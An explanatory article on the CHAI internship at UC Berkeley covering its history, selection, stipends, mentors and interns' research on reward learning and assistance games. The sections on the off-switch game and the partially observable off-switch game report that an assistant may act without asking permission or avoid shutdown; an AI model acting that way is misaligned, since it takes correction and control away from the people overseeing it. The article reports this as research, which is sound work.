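# The CHAI Research Internship at UC Berkeley

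## What is the CHAI internship, and how did it begin?

The CHAI internship is a research placement at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI has taken interns since 2017. Most are students or recent graduates in computer science, mathematics or a related field who want to try research on AI safety. Each spends about three to four months on a project with a mentor, usually a CHAI PhD student or postdoc. The latest known application round, for 2026, closed on 5 October 2025 and offered places in Berkeley or, as a second choice, remotely, according to *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*, a listing on an effective altruism website. No call for 2027 was known as of early December 2026. Earlier rounds mostly closed between October and mid-December, so CHAI may be skipping a year or running late, or it may have posted a call only on its own jobs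 page.

### CHAI and its approach

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded CHAI in 2016 and directs it. CHAI's *Our People* lists faculty at Berkeley, Cornell, Michigan and Princeton, and affiliates in philosophy, law and economics.

CHAI begins with a concern about how researchers normally build AI systems, which is by giving a system an objective and making it as good as possible at achieving it. A capable enough system will then find solutions that people cannot predict, and some of those may do irreversible harm. CHAI (2024) wants to turn the field away from "the capability to achieve arbitrary objectives" and towards provably beneficial behaviour. What is beneficial depends on people, so CHAI sees the work as including parts of the social sciences. Much of its technical work starts from a machine that is unsure what people want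 and has to learn it from what they do.

Three terms from this work recur throughout the interns' projects, and a robot that clears the table after dinner can illustrate all of them. A *reward function* is a rule that gives a number to each outcome or action, and a learning system tries to make that number as large as possible. Suppose the designer's reward function gives the robot one point for every object it takes off the table. The robot clears the dirty plates, but it also takes the newspaper that its owner, Maria, has only half read, because each object earns one point.

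*Reward learning* means inferring the reward function from human behaviour, choices or other evidence instead of writing it by hand. The robot might watch Maria clear the table for a week and see that she always takes the plates but leaves any newspaper that is lying open. A reward function that penalises moving an open newspaper explains this better than one that gives a point per object, so the robot comes to consider the penalty more likely. When the evidence is behaviour, researchers call the method inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward function to behaviour.

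In an *assistance game*, Maria is a second player. She and the robot share a goal that only she knows at the start, so she has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to ask. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a Berkeley PhD student, and his advisers formalized the model in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. CHAI expects the robot to learn much faster through this kind of cooperation than by only watching.

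An example with invented numbers shows why uncertainty matters here. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that Maria has finished with the newspaper, in which case clearing it is worth 1, and a 40% chance that she has not, in which case clearing it is worth −3. Clearing it has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−3) = −0.6, and leaving it is worth 0. If the annoyance of a question subtracts 0.1, then asking and doing as she says is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the robot asks. A robot that is certain each cleared object is worth 1 would get 1 from clearing the newspaper and 0.9 from asking first, so it never asks.

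In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and his advisers applied similar reasoning to what they called the off-switch game, in which a person may want to turn a robot off and the robot can disable the switch. The robot does not know U, the value of its plan to the person. Going ahead regardless is worth the expected value of U, and shutting down is worth 0. Leaving the choice to the person is worth the expected value of whichever is larger, U or 0, which is never worse than the other two options. The argument assumes that the person knows what they want and chooses accordingly. Real people are less reliable, so a robot that is fairly sure of U could do better by ignoring them.

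Jaime Fernández Fisac, another PhD student at the centre, worked with colleagues on a related weakness in assistance games. Earlier solutions assumed that the human and the robot were both perfectly rational and could coordinate in advance. His group modelled a person who acts to teach the robot, and a robot that accounts for both the person's intent to teach and their fallibility. According to CHAI, the results suggest that such robots collaborate more competently.

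### The joint call of 2017

CHAI started the internship jointly with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an independent nonprofit near the Berkeley campus. In early 2017, during CHAI's first year, the two organizations invited applications for a summer of research. They called it "a new and somewhat experimental program" and warned that supervisors would guide the research but would not teach the material.

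Most interns were to come to the San Francisco Bay Area for twelve weeks from early June, though individual dates could vary. The organisers promised to cover basic living expenses and offered help with finding housing and with visa paperwork. By 1 March, applicants sent in a research proposal aimed at a particular adviser or research agenda, but they were free to work on something else once accepted.

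The call named six advisers. Andrew Critch, who belonged to both organisations, offered to supervise work on anything on CHAI's list of open technical problems. He was especially interested in negotiable reinforcement learning, which studies how one machine should act for several people who disagree, and in the game theory of programs that can read each other's source code. Daniel Filan, a CHAI PhD student, offered to supervise work on foundational problems, preference inference, reward engineering and corrigibility, which is the problem of getting a system to accept correction.

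Hadfield-Menell, also at CHAI, wanted people to treat AI safety problems as assistance games. He was especially keen on applicants from theoretical economics. Economists have long studied how an employer can steer a worker with a contract that doesn't cover every case, and a designer who writes a reward function by hand faces much the same problem. He also listed reliability engineering and fairness in machine learning.

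The remaining three advisers, Jessica Taylor, Scott Garrabrant and Patrick LaVictoire, were at MIRI. They offered problems from the institute's two research agendas, one on the theoretical foundations of agents and the other on aligning advanced machine learning systems. Applicants could therefore choose between CHAI's work, which leaned towards learning what people want and cooperating with them, and MIRI's, which leaned towards the theory of what an ideal reasoner would do. What CHAI has published about its first cohort concerns its own kind of work. Beth Barnes, who took part in 2017, implemented and proved properties of algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning and for inverse reward design, a method that treats the reward function a designer wrote down only as evidence of what the designer meant.

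The partnership does not seem to have recruited interns for long. Daniel Filan's *Research internship position at CHAI* (January 2018) advertised a place and linked to the centre's own jobs page. Later calls for applicants came from CHAI.

### The cohorts since then

CHAI has never published a full count of its interns by year, so the programme's size can only be estimated from scattered notices. The earliest, *Congratulations to Our 2017/2018 Intern Cohort!* (2019), names nine people from the first two years: Jordan Alexander, Beth Barnes, Chris Cundy, James Drain, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Matthew Rahtz, Aaron David Tucker, Alex Turner and Steven Wang. Nine is a minimum, since CHAI introduced most of these names with the word "include". By then the internship was already close to its present form, and each intern worked on their own project with a PhD student as mentor. Rahtz, who interned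 in 2018, said he was leaving with "a very different view on what kind of research is valuable".

The application deadline has also moved about five months earlier since the internship began. The first deadline was 1 March. In *CHAI Internship applications are due by 12/15*, Martin Fukui (2019), CHAI's assistant director, told undergraduate and graduate students to apply for the 2020 internships by 15 December 2019. He asked readers to spread the news because the centre relied partly on word of mouth. A year later CHAI (2020) set a deadline of 13 December, with an earlier one in November for people who wanted a quick answer. By 2023 the deadline was 13 November, according to *chai internship applications are open due nov 13*, and for 2026 it was early October.

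In 2021, during the pandemic, CHAI took on its largest cohort up to then. CHAI (2021) announced sixteen "collaborators and interns", all of whom its graduate students would mentor remotely. Thirteen were interns in the strict sense. Joar Skalse of Oxford and Oliver Richardson of Cornell joined as collaborators, and the notice lists Antoni Lorente, who was to work with the PhD student Tom Gilbert through the autumn, without a title. CHAI's staff page now lists all three as former interns, so CHAI evidently made little distinction between interns and collaborators.

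Only three of those thirteen interns came from American universities (Berkeley, Yale and MIT). Three were at Cambridge, and the others were at Oxford, Amsterdam, Zürich, Munich, Aachen, Melbourne and Hong Kong. Remote work must have made it easier for people abroad to take part, though CHAI had invited foreign applicants from the start. At least five of the sixteen interns worked with the same PhD student, Adam Gleave, and four of them (Skalse, Richardson, Erik Jenner and Matthew Farrugia-Roberts) studied reward functions or how machines learn them.

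There is no comparable announcement for later years, but the names of some interns are available. CHAI's interns listed in September 2026 included Dillon Sandhu, a PhD student at Duke University who is testing whether agents built on language models will yield control when they would otherwise fail. Juan Liévano, a mathematician from Bogotá, will work on learning algorithms for settings where a mistake is irreversible. Alina Yang, an MIT undergraduate, works on faster approximate reasoning in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain facts depend on one another.

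Counting the names on that page would not give the size of a cohort. The list of current interns still includes Mohamad Danesh, who is listed as an upcoming intern for summer 2024. Pavel Czempin appears twice, once as a former intern from Munich and once as a current one from the University of Southern California, and Krasheninnikov worked at CHAI three times. The former interns also include Jess Riedel, a physicist who is described in his entry as a visiting scholar.

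The page also lists people from a separate policy internship, which CHAI (2024) advertised in spring 2024 for students who wanted to turn policy goals into technical requirements and technical concerns into policy. For example, Ala'a Tamam, a student of data science and international affairs at Northeastern University, has the title of policy intern.

The range of research topics has also widened since 2017. An undated list of CHAI mentors covers recommender systems, fairness in health care and the inner workings of neural networks. Of these, the first advisers had singled out only fairness. Assistance games also remain a topic. Mark Bedaywi, one of the mentors, asks what makes it hard to build agents that satisfy a user's preferences when the agents are initially uncertain of them.

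### Who pays

Much of the known funding for interns reaches CHAI through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports university research groups. BERI can employ people who work in groups it does not run. For example, it employs Russell's executive assistant, who works at CHAI. The two organisations have worked together since the internship's first year. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $403,890 to BERI, which had drawn up a budget for its collaboration with CHAI.

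Open Philanthropy later recommended a grant specifically for the internship, to cover research stipends, software and computing time. In April 2025, the funder's website listed the amount as $500,000 over two years. In Longterm Wiki's grant database, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* lists $1,050,000 over two years and notes that the amount changed in May 2025. The rest of the wording is almost identical, so the two figures very probably describe one grant before and after an increase. The larger figure is the better guess for the final amount, although only the database supports it.

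The difference affects how many interns the money could support. CHAI offered in-person interns $5,000 a month for 2026, or $20,000 for a four-month stay. At that rate, $250,000 a year would pay for about twelve stays, and $525,000 for about twenty-six. These are upper limits for the grant, which also covers software and compute, but CHAI may have had other money for interns. No later grant for the internship has been found.

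## How are interns chosen, paid and supervised?

CHAI first screens applicants through a written application and a programming test. Individual mentors then decide whom to interview and accept. The fullest description of this process is in the call for applications that closed on 13 November 2023. CHAI was still using at least the initial screening two years later.

### Who can apply

Applicants in 2023 needed a background in mathematics and computer science. Research experience in machine learning was a strong advantage but not required. CHAI's examples of suitable applicants ranged from undergraduates to PhD students and professional software engineers. CHAI had used nearly the same wording in 2020, but then it wanted people who hoped to move into "provably beneficial AI research". By 2023 it had changed this phrase to "technical AI safety research", which covers much work unrelated to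 assistance games.

For 2026, a background in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or a related field was enough, according to *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*. In both rounds, people from any country could apply, and internships typically lasted 12 to 16 weeks with a flexible start date.

### The four phases

In 2023 applicants sent a résumé, an academic transcript and either a cover letter or a research proposal. CHAI then planned four phases, though it warned that the dates might change:

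1. Initial review, with answers by late November. CHAI looked at motivation, research potential, grades, experience and programming ability, among other things.
2. An online programming test for everyone who passed the review, with answers by late December.
3. Interviews, starting in early to mid January. Each mentor who was interested in an applicant got in touch directly, so one person could have several interviews.
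4. Offers, by early to mid February. Each offer came from a particular mentor.

Most interns would start around April or May, on a date agreed with their mentor. Applicants who received a competing offer could ask CHAI for a faster answer.

CHAI used the cover letter or research proposal mainly to match applicants with projects. Most interns arrive with a general interest in AI safety but no project, and they join a mentor who already has an idea that suits their skills. CHAI asked these applicants for a cover letter explaining why they preferred CHAI to other research groups, what they hoped to get out of the internship and which parts of AI interested them. They could say that they wanted to find out whether research was a good career for them. Applicants with a project in mind could instead send a research proposal describing it and the kind of mentorship they wanted.

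Suppose that Leila, a master's student in mathematics in Lisbon, applied in that round. She has no project, so she writes in her cover letter that she wants to understand why learning systems fail in unfamiliar situations. She passes the review in November and the test in December. In January two mentors write to her. One wants to train software agents to ask for help when a task is beyond their abilities, and has already built an environment to test them in. The other wants to prove limits on what a machine can learn from watching people who make mistakes. Both offer her a place in February, and she chooses the second project because it involves more mathematics. If the first mentor had been the only one to make an offer, she could have accepted it or turned down the internship.

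Under this system, a good applicant can pass the review and the test but get no offer because no mentor that year has a project that fits. The advantage is that interns know who their supervisor will be before they accept an offer. Some comparable programmes match people with mentors later. The AI company Anthropic, for example, says its mentors pitch their ideas to people who are already fellows, and the fellows choose among them.

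The first applicants, in 2017, had to provide much more evidence of research ability than later ones. Besides the research proposal, they each had to send a piece of technical writing they had produced as main author. The organisers expected most successful applicants to have or be pursuing a PhD, or else to be exceptional students with publications or projects close to AI safety. The organisers did not mention a programming test, and applicants were to hear back by 20 March, less than three weeks after the deadline. The later process takes about three months, but it is open to good programmers who have never formulated their own research problem.

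### The round that closed in October 2025

The pseudonymous applicant yeedrag (2025) describes the start of the 2026 round in a blog post, *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*. yeedrag reports spending an hour on the application and two hours on an online programming test, with no references needed. CHAI therefore kept the first two phases for that round.

The test offered a choice of three problems. One was Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move in a game by simulating many possible continuations. Another was a decision tree, which classifies things through a series of questions about them. yeedrag chose the third, a variant of byte-pair encoding, which is a method of splitting text into pieces for a language model. The standard algorithm starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most common adjacent pair. Given the text "low lower lowest",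 it might first join "l" and "o" into "lo", and then "lo" and "w" into "low". yeedrag thought this problem wasn't very difficult for someone who knows the method, but had heard that the tree search was very hard. If so, a candidate's score may depend partly on which problem they pick.

CHAI accidentally emailed every applicant an invitation to the second stage. An hour later it sent a rejection to those who had not got through, and a week after that it sent them another. Some of the people yeedrag knew were upset about this.

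yeedrag scored 600 out of 600 on the test but had no invitation to an interview by 17 December, ten weeks after the deadline. In the 2023 timetable, interviews were to begin about eight or nine weeks after the deadline. CHAI may have been running late, or it may already have contacted other people. The account ends there, so it does not confirm the last two phases. CHAI very probably kept them, though, since its undated list of mentors tells applicants that they can name the people they would most like to work with.

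### Pay, and how it compares

Interns in Berkeley receive $5,000 a month and remote interns $3,500. A 12- to 16-week internship therefore pays about $13,800 to $18,400 in person, or $9,700 to $12,900 remotely. The 2026 rates were the same as in the 2023 call.

Two larger programmes compete for many of the same people. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a nonprofit fellowship that places people with mentors at AI companies and research organisations. The Anthropic Fellows Program funds people to do safety research with Anthropic's staff. The table shows the terms MATS offered for summer 2026 and those Anthropic offered for its May and July 2026 cohorts.

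| | CHAI, 2026 | MATS, summer 2026 | Anthropic Fellows, May and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12–16 weeks | 12 weeks | 4 months |
| Pay | $5,000 a month in person, $3,500 remote | $15,000 in total | $3,850 a week |
| Pay per week (approximate) | $1,150 in person, $800 remote | $1,250 | $3,850 |
| Computing budget | None advertised | $12,000 | About $15,000 a month |
| Housing, meals and travel | None advertised | Covered | None advertised |

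CHAI pays in-person interns only slightly less cash than MATS did. The larger difference is that MATS also covered housing, meals and travel, while CHAI interns have to find a room in Berkeley and, judging by the advertised terms, pay for it out of their stipend. Anthropic paid more than three times as much per week as either program, about $67,000 over four months.

A proof about reward functions needs hardly any computing, but experiments on large language models can be expensive. CHAI's grant for the internship covers some computing time, but interns can't tell from the advertised terms how much, if any, they will get.

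CHAI accepts international applicants, an advantage over Anthropic's fellowship. Anthropic's fellows already needed permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, because the company could not sponsor their visas. MATS was also open to all nationalities.

Pay at the other programmes has changed since then. For its ten-week autumn programme in 2026, MATS offered $5,000 a month, the same as CHAI's in-person rate, and also covered housing, meals and travel. For the winter programme that starts in January 2027, MATS raised the stipend to $6,400 a month and the computing budget for technical work to as much as $16,000 a month. Anthropic advertised $4,615 a week for fellows in economics and policy starting in January 2027, though the rate for its safety researchers may differ. If CHAI runs another round at $5,000 a month, its pay will be even further behind.

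### Mentors and life at the centre

An intern leads a project with advice from a mentor. After the first two cohorts, CHAI described PhD students who guided their interns from the start of a project to publication. MATS assigns each fellow a research manager in addition to a mentor. CHAI advertises no equivalent role, so an intern's experience probably depends heavily on one supervisor.

CHAI says its latest list of mentors is tentative and includes seven people, but it profiles ten, perhaps because someone added names without changing the number. Most of the mentors whose positions are clear are PhD students, but Jonathan Stray is a senior scientist.

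Several of them work on how a machine should act when it does not know enough. Ben Plaut studies how models handle unfamiliar inputs. A robot that has never seen a vase, for example, cannot know whether breaking one is good, bad or neutral, and Plaut wants to train such systems to notice their uncertainty and ask for help or do nothing. Besides assistance games, Mark Bedaywi studies how to build machines that are mathematically guaranteed to cooperate with people. Karim Abdel Sadek is interested in better ways to learn preferences and in giving people and AI systems the right incentives when they work together. He would also supervise projects on other topics he might find interesting.

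Bhaskar Mishra studies probabilistic inference, or working out how likely something is from the available evidence. In a large network of related facts, using all the evidence can take too long, so one of his projects uses reinforcement learning to teach a system which evidence to consider and which to ignore. Alina Yang's work on faster reasoning in Bayesian networks, mentioned above, is close to Mishra's, and Dillon Sandhu's work on agents that yield control is close to Plaut's. Both interns could plausibly have joined a mentor's existing research, although CHAI's list does not say who supervises whom.

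Other mentors work on problems very different from those in the 2017 call. Stray studies how search engines, chatbots and recommender systems choose what people see, and how those choices affect well-being, political polarisation and conflict. His work includes experiments and conversations with people in industry. Sidhika Balachandar works on fairness and health care where data on outcomes are missing or biased, for example when a hospital has test results only for the patients whom doctors decided to test. Raj Movva uses AI models to find new hypotheses in medical data such as X-rays, biopsies and clinical notes.

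The remaining three do work closer to basic research on learning. Cameron Allen studies how agents can learn simplified models of the world and decide what to remember. Julian Yocum studies what neural networks learn and how they learn it, using ideas from physics and neuroscience. Aly Lidayan works on curiosity-driven learning and goals in people and machines, and prefers projects that combine theory with experiments. A student who wants to run behavioural experiments or prove theorems could therefore find a supervisor at CHAI, but might have only two or three realistic choices.

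Interns also meet the rest of the centre. In its 2020 call, CHAI promised weekly seminars, social lunches and a place at its annual workshop. CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) describes the workshop as a retreat for about 250 invited researchers, practitioners and policymakers. A few days with them could be very useful to someone new to the field, though a remote intern may find it harder to attend.

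People who miss a round or do not get a place can still take part in CHAI's work in smaller ways. The *Work With Us* page has a form for anyone who wants to collaborate on research, and people already at Berkeley can come to the weekly seminars.

### The policy internship

The 2024 policy internship had a shorter selection process. CHAI announced it on 2 April with a deadline of 17 April, and planned to reply to most applicants by late April and hold interviews between then and early May. The first review used nearly the same criteria as the technical internship but left out programming ability, and there was no programming test.

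Applicants had to be current undergraduate or graduate students, so working engineers could not apply as they could for the technical internship, but students of political science or public policy could. The internship was in person only. The other terms were similar to the technical internship's: $5,000 a month for 12 to 16 weeks, a CHAI mentor, weekly seminars and the annual workshop. Interns were also expected to publish their findings as first authors, which is ambitious in so short a time.

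### The odds of getting in

No acceptance rate or number of applicants has been found for the CHAI internship. CHAI took sixteen people in 2021, and a recent cohort is unlikely to be many times larger, given that there are seven to ten mentors. MATS is much larger, with 120 fellows in its summer 2026 programme, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

Similar programmes are hard to get into. The guide *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* puts the acceptance rate at about 5% for MATS in summer 2026 and at most 1.6% for the Anthropic Fellows Program in autumn 2025, which had 32 participants and more than 2,000 applications. The guide estimates that full-time, paid fellowships of this kind generally accept between 3% and 10% of applicants. CHAI's rate may well be similar, but that is a guess based on these other programmes. With sixteen places, the rate would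 be 5% if 320 people applied and 1.6% if 1,000 did, and CHAI has published nothing that indicates which is closer.

Even a reliable average would be of little use to a particular applicant, because so much depends on whether a mentor has a suitable project that year. Applying at least takes little time. yeedrag spent three hours on CHAI's application and test, compared with 22 hours on the MATS application. The shorter process may also mean that more people apply to CHAI for each place.

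## What did the interns' research find?

The best-documented research by CHAI interns is about how a machine can work out what people want and when it should leave a decision to them. The papers from 2019 to 2022 are about reward learning. Two later papers are about assistance games. One identifies a gap in the theory, and the other applies the theory successfully to a much larger task than anyone had tried before.

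### What an unbroken vase reveals

People who give a robot a task rarely list everything it should leave alone. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) looked for this missing information in the robot's surroundings. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. But the vase is still whole after Alice has been walking around the room for some time, which would be unlikely if she didn't mind breaking it.

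Suppose the vase has a 95% chance of surviving if Alice cares about it and a 30% chance if she doesn't (these numbers are invented), and the robot initially considers the two cases equally likely. After seeing the vase intact, it should put the chance that she cares at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.3), or 76%. The robot learns almost nothing from the carpets, because they would look the same either way.

The algorithm applies this reasoning to many possible reward functions. For each one, it calculates how likely a mostly rational person would be to take each sequence of actions that could have led to the present state. It then looks for the reward function that best explains the present state and adds it to the reward for the robot's task.

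The researchers tested the algorithm in small grid worlds against two methods that penalise side effects, one by penalising any change to the surroundings and the other by penalising actions that put some states out of reach. Both methods avoided breaking the vase. In a world with a moving toy train, however, the method that penalised any change broke the train at once to keep it in the same place. In another world, the train needed a new battery, but the robot's only instruction was to reach a door. Both methods let the train stop because they counted using a battery as a side effect. The new algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and supplied the battery. It also harvested apples without instructions after seeing two apples in a basket.

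The method failed when the vase stood somewhere Alice had no reason to walk. The unbroken vase was then no evidence of what she wanted, so the robot broke it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered routes on which she would have had to avoid the vase. A more serious limit is that the robot had to know exactly how its world worked, and the researchers chose by hand which features could matter. The method also misses things that people value but did not bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere.

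Dmitrii Krasheninnikov shares first authorship with Rohin Shah, then a CHAI PhD student. CHAI confirms that Krasheninnikov worked on the algorithm during one of his stays there. The third author, Jordan Alexander, was also an intern.

A later intern, David Lindner, worked with Shah to make the idea usable in settings too complex for a computer to go through every possible past. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to pick out useful features and infer which actions led to a given state, so that an agent could simulate the past by working backwards. In simulated physics environments, the algorithm reproduced a particular skill after seeing a single state. However, that state came from an agent performing the skill optimally, which makes it much cleaner evidence than the state of a room where someone has been living.

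### What no amount of data can settle

Several reward functions often explain the same evidence equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies which ones remain possible even with unlimited data, and when this ambiguity matters.

Suppose Maria's robot can fetch her coffee from the kitchen or tea from the dining room. Either trip takes one step to enter the room and another to deliver the drink. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. Maria's reward function gives 10 for delivering coffee, 4 for delivering tea and nothing for entering a room. At the start, the coffee trip is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the tea trip is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

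A different reward function could give 9 for entering the kitchen and 0 for delivering the coffee, but treat tea as before. The coffee trip would still be worth 9, so the robot couldn't find out which reward function is Maria's by watching or comparing any number of complete trips.

This is an example of potential shaping, which researchers have known since 1999 does not change which behaviour is best. It assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. The discount γ is 0.9 here, so if Φ is 10 in the kitchen and 0 everywhere else, entering the kitchen adds 9 to the reward and leaving it subtracts 10.

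Skalse and colleagues describe other changes that can go unnoticed. For instance, a learning algorithm cannot work out the reward for an event from data collected in an environment where that event cannot happen. While the coffee machine works, the robot never leaves the kitchen empty-handed. Potential shaping would set the reward for leaving empty-handed at −10, which cancels the 9 for going in, but the algorithm could just as well set it at 0. If the machine then breaks, the robot will still go to the kitchen for the 9 points and come back with nothing, when Maria would have liked tea instead.

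The paper's framework groups together reward functions that a source of data cannot distinguish. The data are good enough for a purpose, such as finding the best behaviour in one house, if all the reward functions within each group give the same answer for that purpose. A source that divides the reward functions into finer groups is more informative. Comparing unfinished trips would help in Maria's house, because her own reward function gives 0 for stepping into either room, while the alternative gives 9 for the kitchen and 0 for the dining room. But once a step of the calculation loses a distinction between reward functions, no later step can recover it.

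The analysis covers idealised settings with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. It does not address how much can be learned from a small sample, but designers can still use it to identify in advance when collecting more of the same data would be pointless.

Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, a 2021 intern, shares first authorship with Joar Skalse, whom CHAI had announced as a collaborator. Their mentor, Adam Gleave, is the last author. The paper appeared in 2023 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences.

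### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

In the 2017 off-switch game, a machine never loses anything by leaving the decision to a rational person, as long as the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues dropped that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) and found that a machine can then do better by sometimes acting without permission, even if it has the same goal as the person.

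In their first example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant obtains a piece of code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The assistant can run the code, ask first or drop the matter. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

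| | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person still doesn't know which code the assistant has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5) / 2 = −1 on average, so the person refuses, which is worth 0. On version 2.0, running it is worth (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2 on average, so the person agrees. The overall average is (0 + 2) / 2 = 1.

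The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person can then infer that any code they are asked about is modern, so they refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, the highest the pair can achieve. Legacy code still runs on version 2.0, as it did when the assistant always asked. The person would have stopped it only if they had known it was legacy code.

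The assistant would do better still by telling the person which code it had. It could then always ask, and the average would be (3 + 0 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that a machine able to report everything it has observed loses nothing by always deferring.

Partial remedies are less reliable. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0 and two other types of code, a person who sees only the first digit of the version number gets the best average result, 1, if the assistant always asks. When the person sees the full number, the best strategy is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. This raises the average to 4/3, compared with 7/6 for always asking, but leaves the person in control of fewer decisions. Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less, and so can slightly better communication. The researchers constructed games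 in which allowing one extra message takes the assistant from always deferring to almost never deferring.

This isn't obviously a problem, since the person gets a higher payoff. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may leave out part of what people care about, so a machine could avoid shutdown to pursue an incomplete goal. That concern is reasonable, but the examples can't show how often it would arise. The model also assumes a single round, a payoff shared by the person and the machine, and questions that don't reduce that payoff. Most of the results assume a perfectly rational person as well. The results show that simple fixes can backfire but not that they usually do, and the researchers themselves ask whether cases like theirs are common in the real world.

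Andrew Garber had just finished a statistics degree at Harvard when he came to CHAI to work on this problem with Scott Emmons and Rohan Subramani. Garber, Subramani and Linus Luu are joint first authors. Emmons, the last author, had already supervised an intern, Leon Lang, on a related project about people who see only part of what is going on.

### Building a house with an assistant

A person can solve the file-deletion game with pencil and paper. Larger assistance games are much harder, because the machine has to act while unsure which of a huge number of possible goals the person has. Earlier experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰, based on Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks.

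A person and an AI assistant build a house together in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, but only the person can see the plan. Every correct placement or removal of a block earns them both a point, and every wrong one loses them a point. Some jobs, such as digging the foundation, need little knowledge of the plan. The assistant has to pick up clues about the decorations from what the person does.

The researchers first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that makes actions more likely if they lead to high rewards. The assistant didn't know the plan and got most of its first blocks wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. After several adjustments, the best version built only 7% of the house.

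AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from acting on it. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess at a superhuman level by using Monte Carlo tree search. To simulate possible continuations, AlphaZero has to know what each move leads to and what the result is worth. The building assistant knows neither, because the next state depends on the person and the reward depends on the hidden plan. AssistanceZero therefore works as follows:

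1. A neural network predicts which type of block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. It also suggests actions and estimates future rewards.
2. The tree search uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions and choose one.
3. After each batch of games, training brings the network's suggestions closer to the search's choices, and its predictions closer to the real plans, actions and rewards.

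In the same simulated test as PPO, the new assistant built 27% of the house and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so the extra computing at the moment of decision does not explain its advantage.

Training also required a realistic simulated person. The researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared several models with them. After five minutes, real people had finished 42% of the house, but a model trained only to maximise reward had finished 97%. A model that only imitated people reached 17%, because its small errors added up. A model that combined imitation with planning reached 44%, and the researchers used it for the final comparison.

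There they tested two other kinds of assistant. One worked like a code-completion tool, predicting the person's next action and taking it when confident enough. The other started from the same model and then learned to imitate a human expert assistant, much as developers first train chatbots on example answers. In a separate study, real people built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order.

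| Assistant | Simulated person's actions | Share built by assistant | Helpfulness rated by real people (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Completion-style | 240 | 2.3% | Not tested |
| Imitation of an expert | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | Not tested | Not tested | 4.0 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break other wrong blocks itself.

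The comparison somewhat favours AssistanceZero, because the imitation-trained assistant could learn the expert's role from only nine recorded sessions, while AssistanceZero could practise with a simulated person throughout its training. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers, because single moves in the building game are hard to judge. The study is therefore good evidence that researchers can solve large assistance games, but weaker evidence that this would produce better chatbots. For chatbots, the paper only proposes having a language model practise on simulated users whose tasks it doesn't know at first.

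Lukas Berglund, then finishing a mathematics degree at Vanderbilt University, spent a summer with his mentor, Cassidy Laidlaw, creating what CHAI describes as a benchmark for assistance games with unknown goals. The building game is very probably that benchmark. Laidlaw is first among the paper's eight authors and Berglund is fifth.

### Asking for help, and other work

Recent interns have also studied agents that hand over control in situations they can't handle. For his 2024 internship, Mohamad Danesh planned to work with the postdoc Khanh Nguyen on when an agent should yield control and when it should request it. Juan Liévano's project with Ben Plaut, on irreversible mistakes, addresses a related problem, because an agent that could make such mistakes cannot safely learn by trial and error what to ask about. CHAI gives the aims of both projects but no results.

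Other interns have worked on topics further from reward learning. Stephen Casper and Shlomi Hod worked with Daniel Filan on making neural networks easier to interpret, which Casper tried to do by dividing them into modules. Several interns have studied adversarial robustness, which is how well AI systems perform when someone tries to make them fail.

### Do most projects lead to first-author workshop papers?

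Most projects lead to first-author workshop papers, according to *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*. The listing has a notice that its text is AI-generated, so the claim needs checking. Workshops usually run alongside a large conference and accept shorter or less finished work than the main conference.

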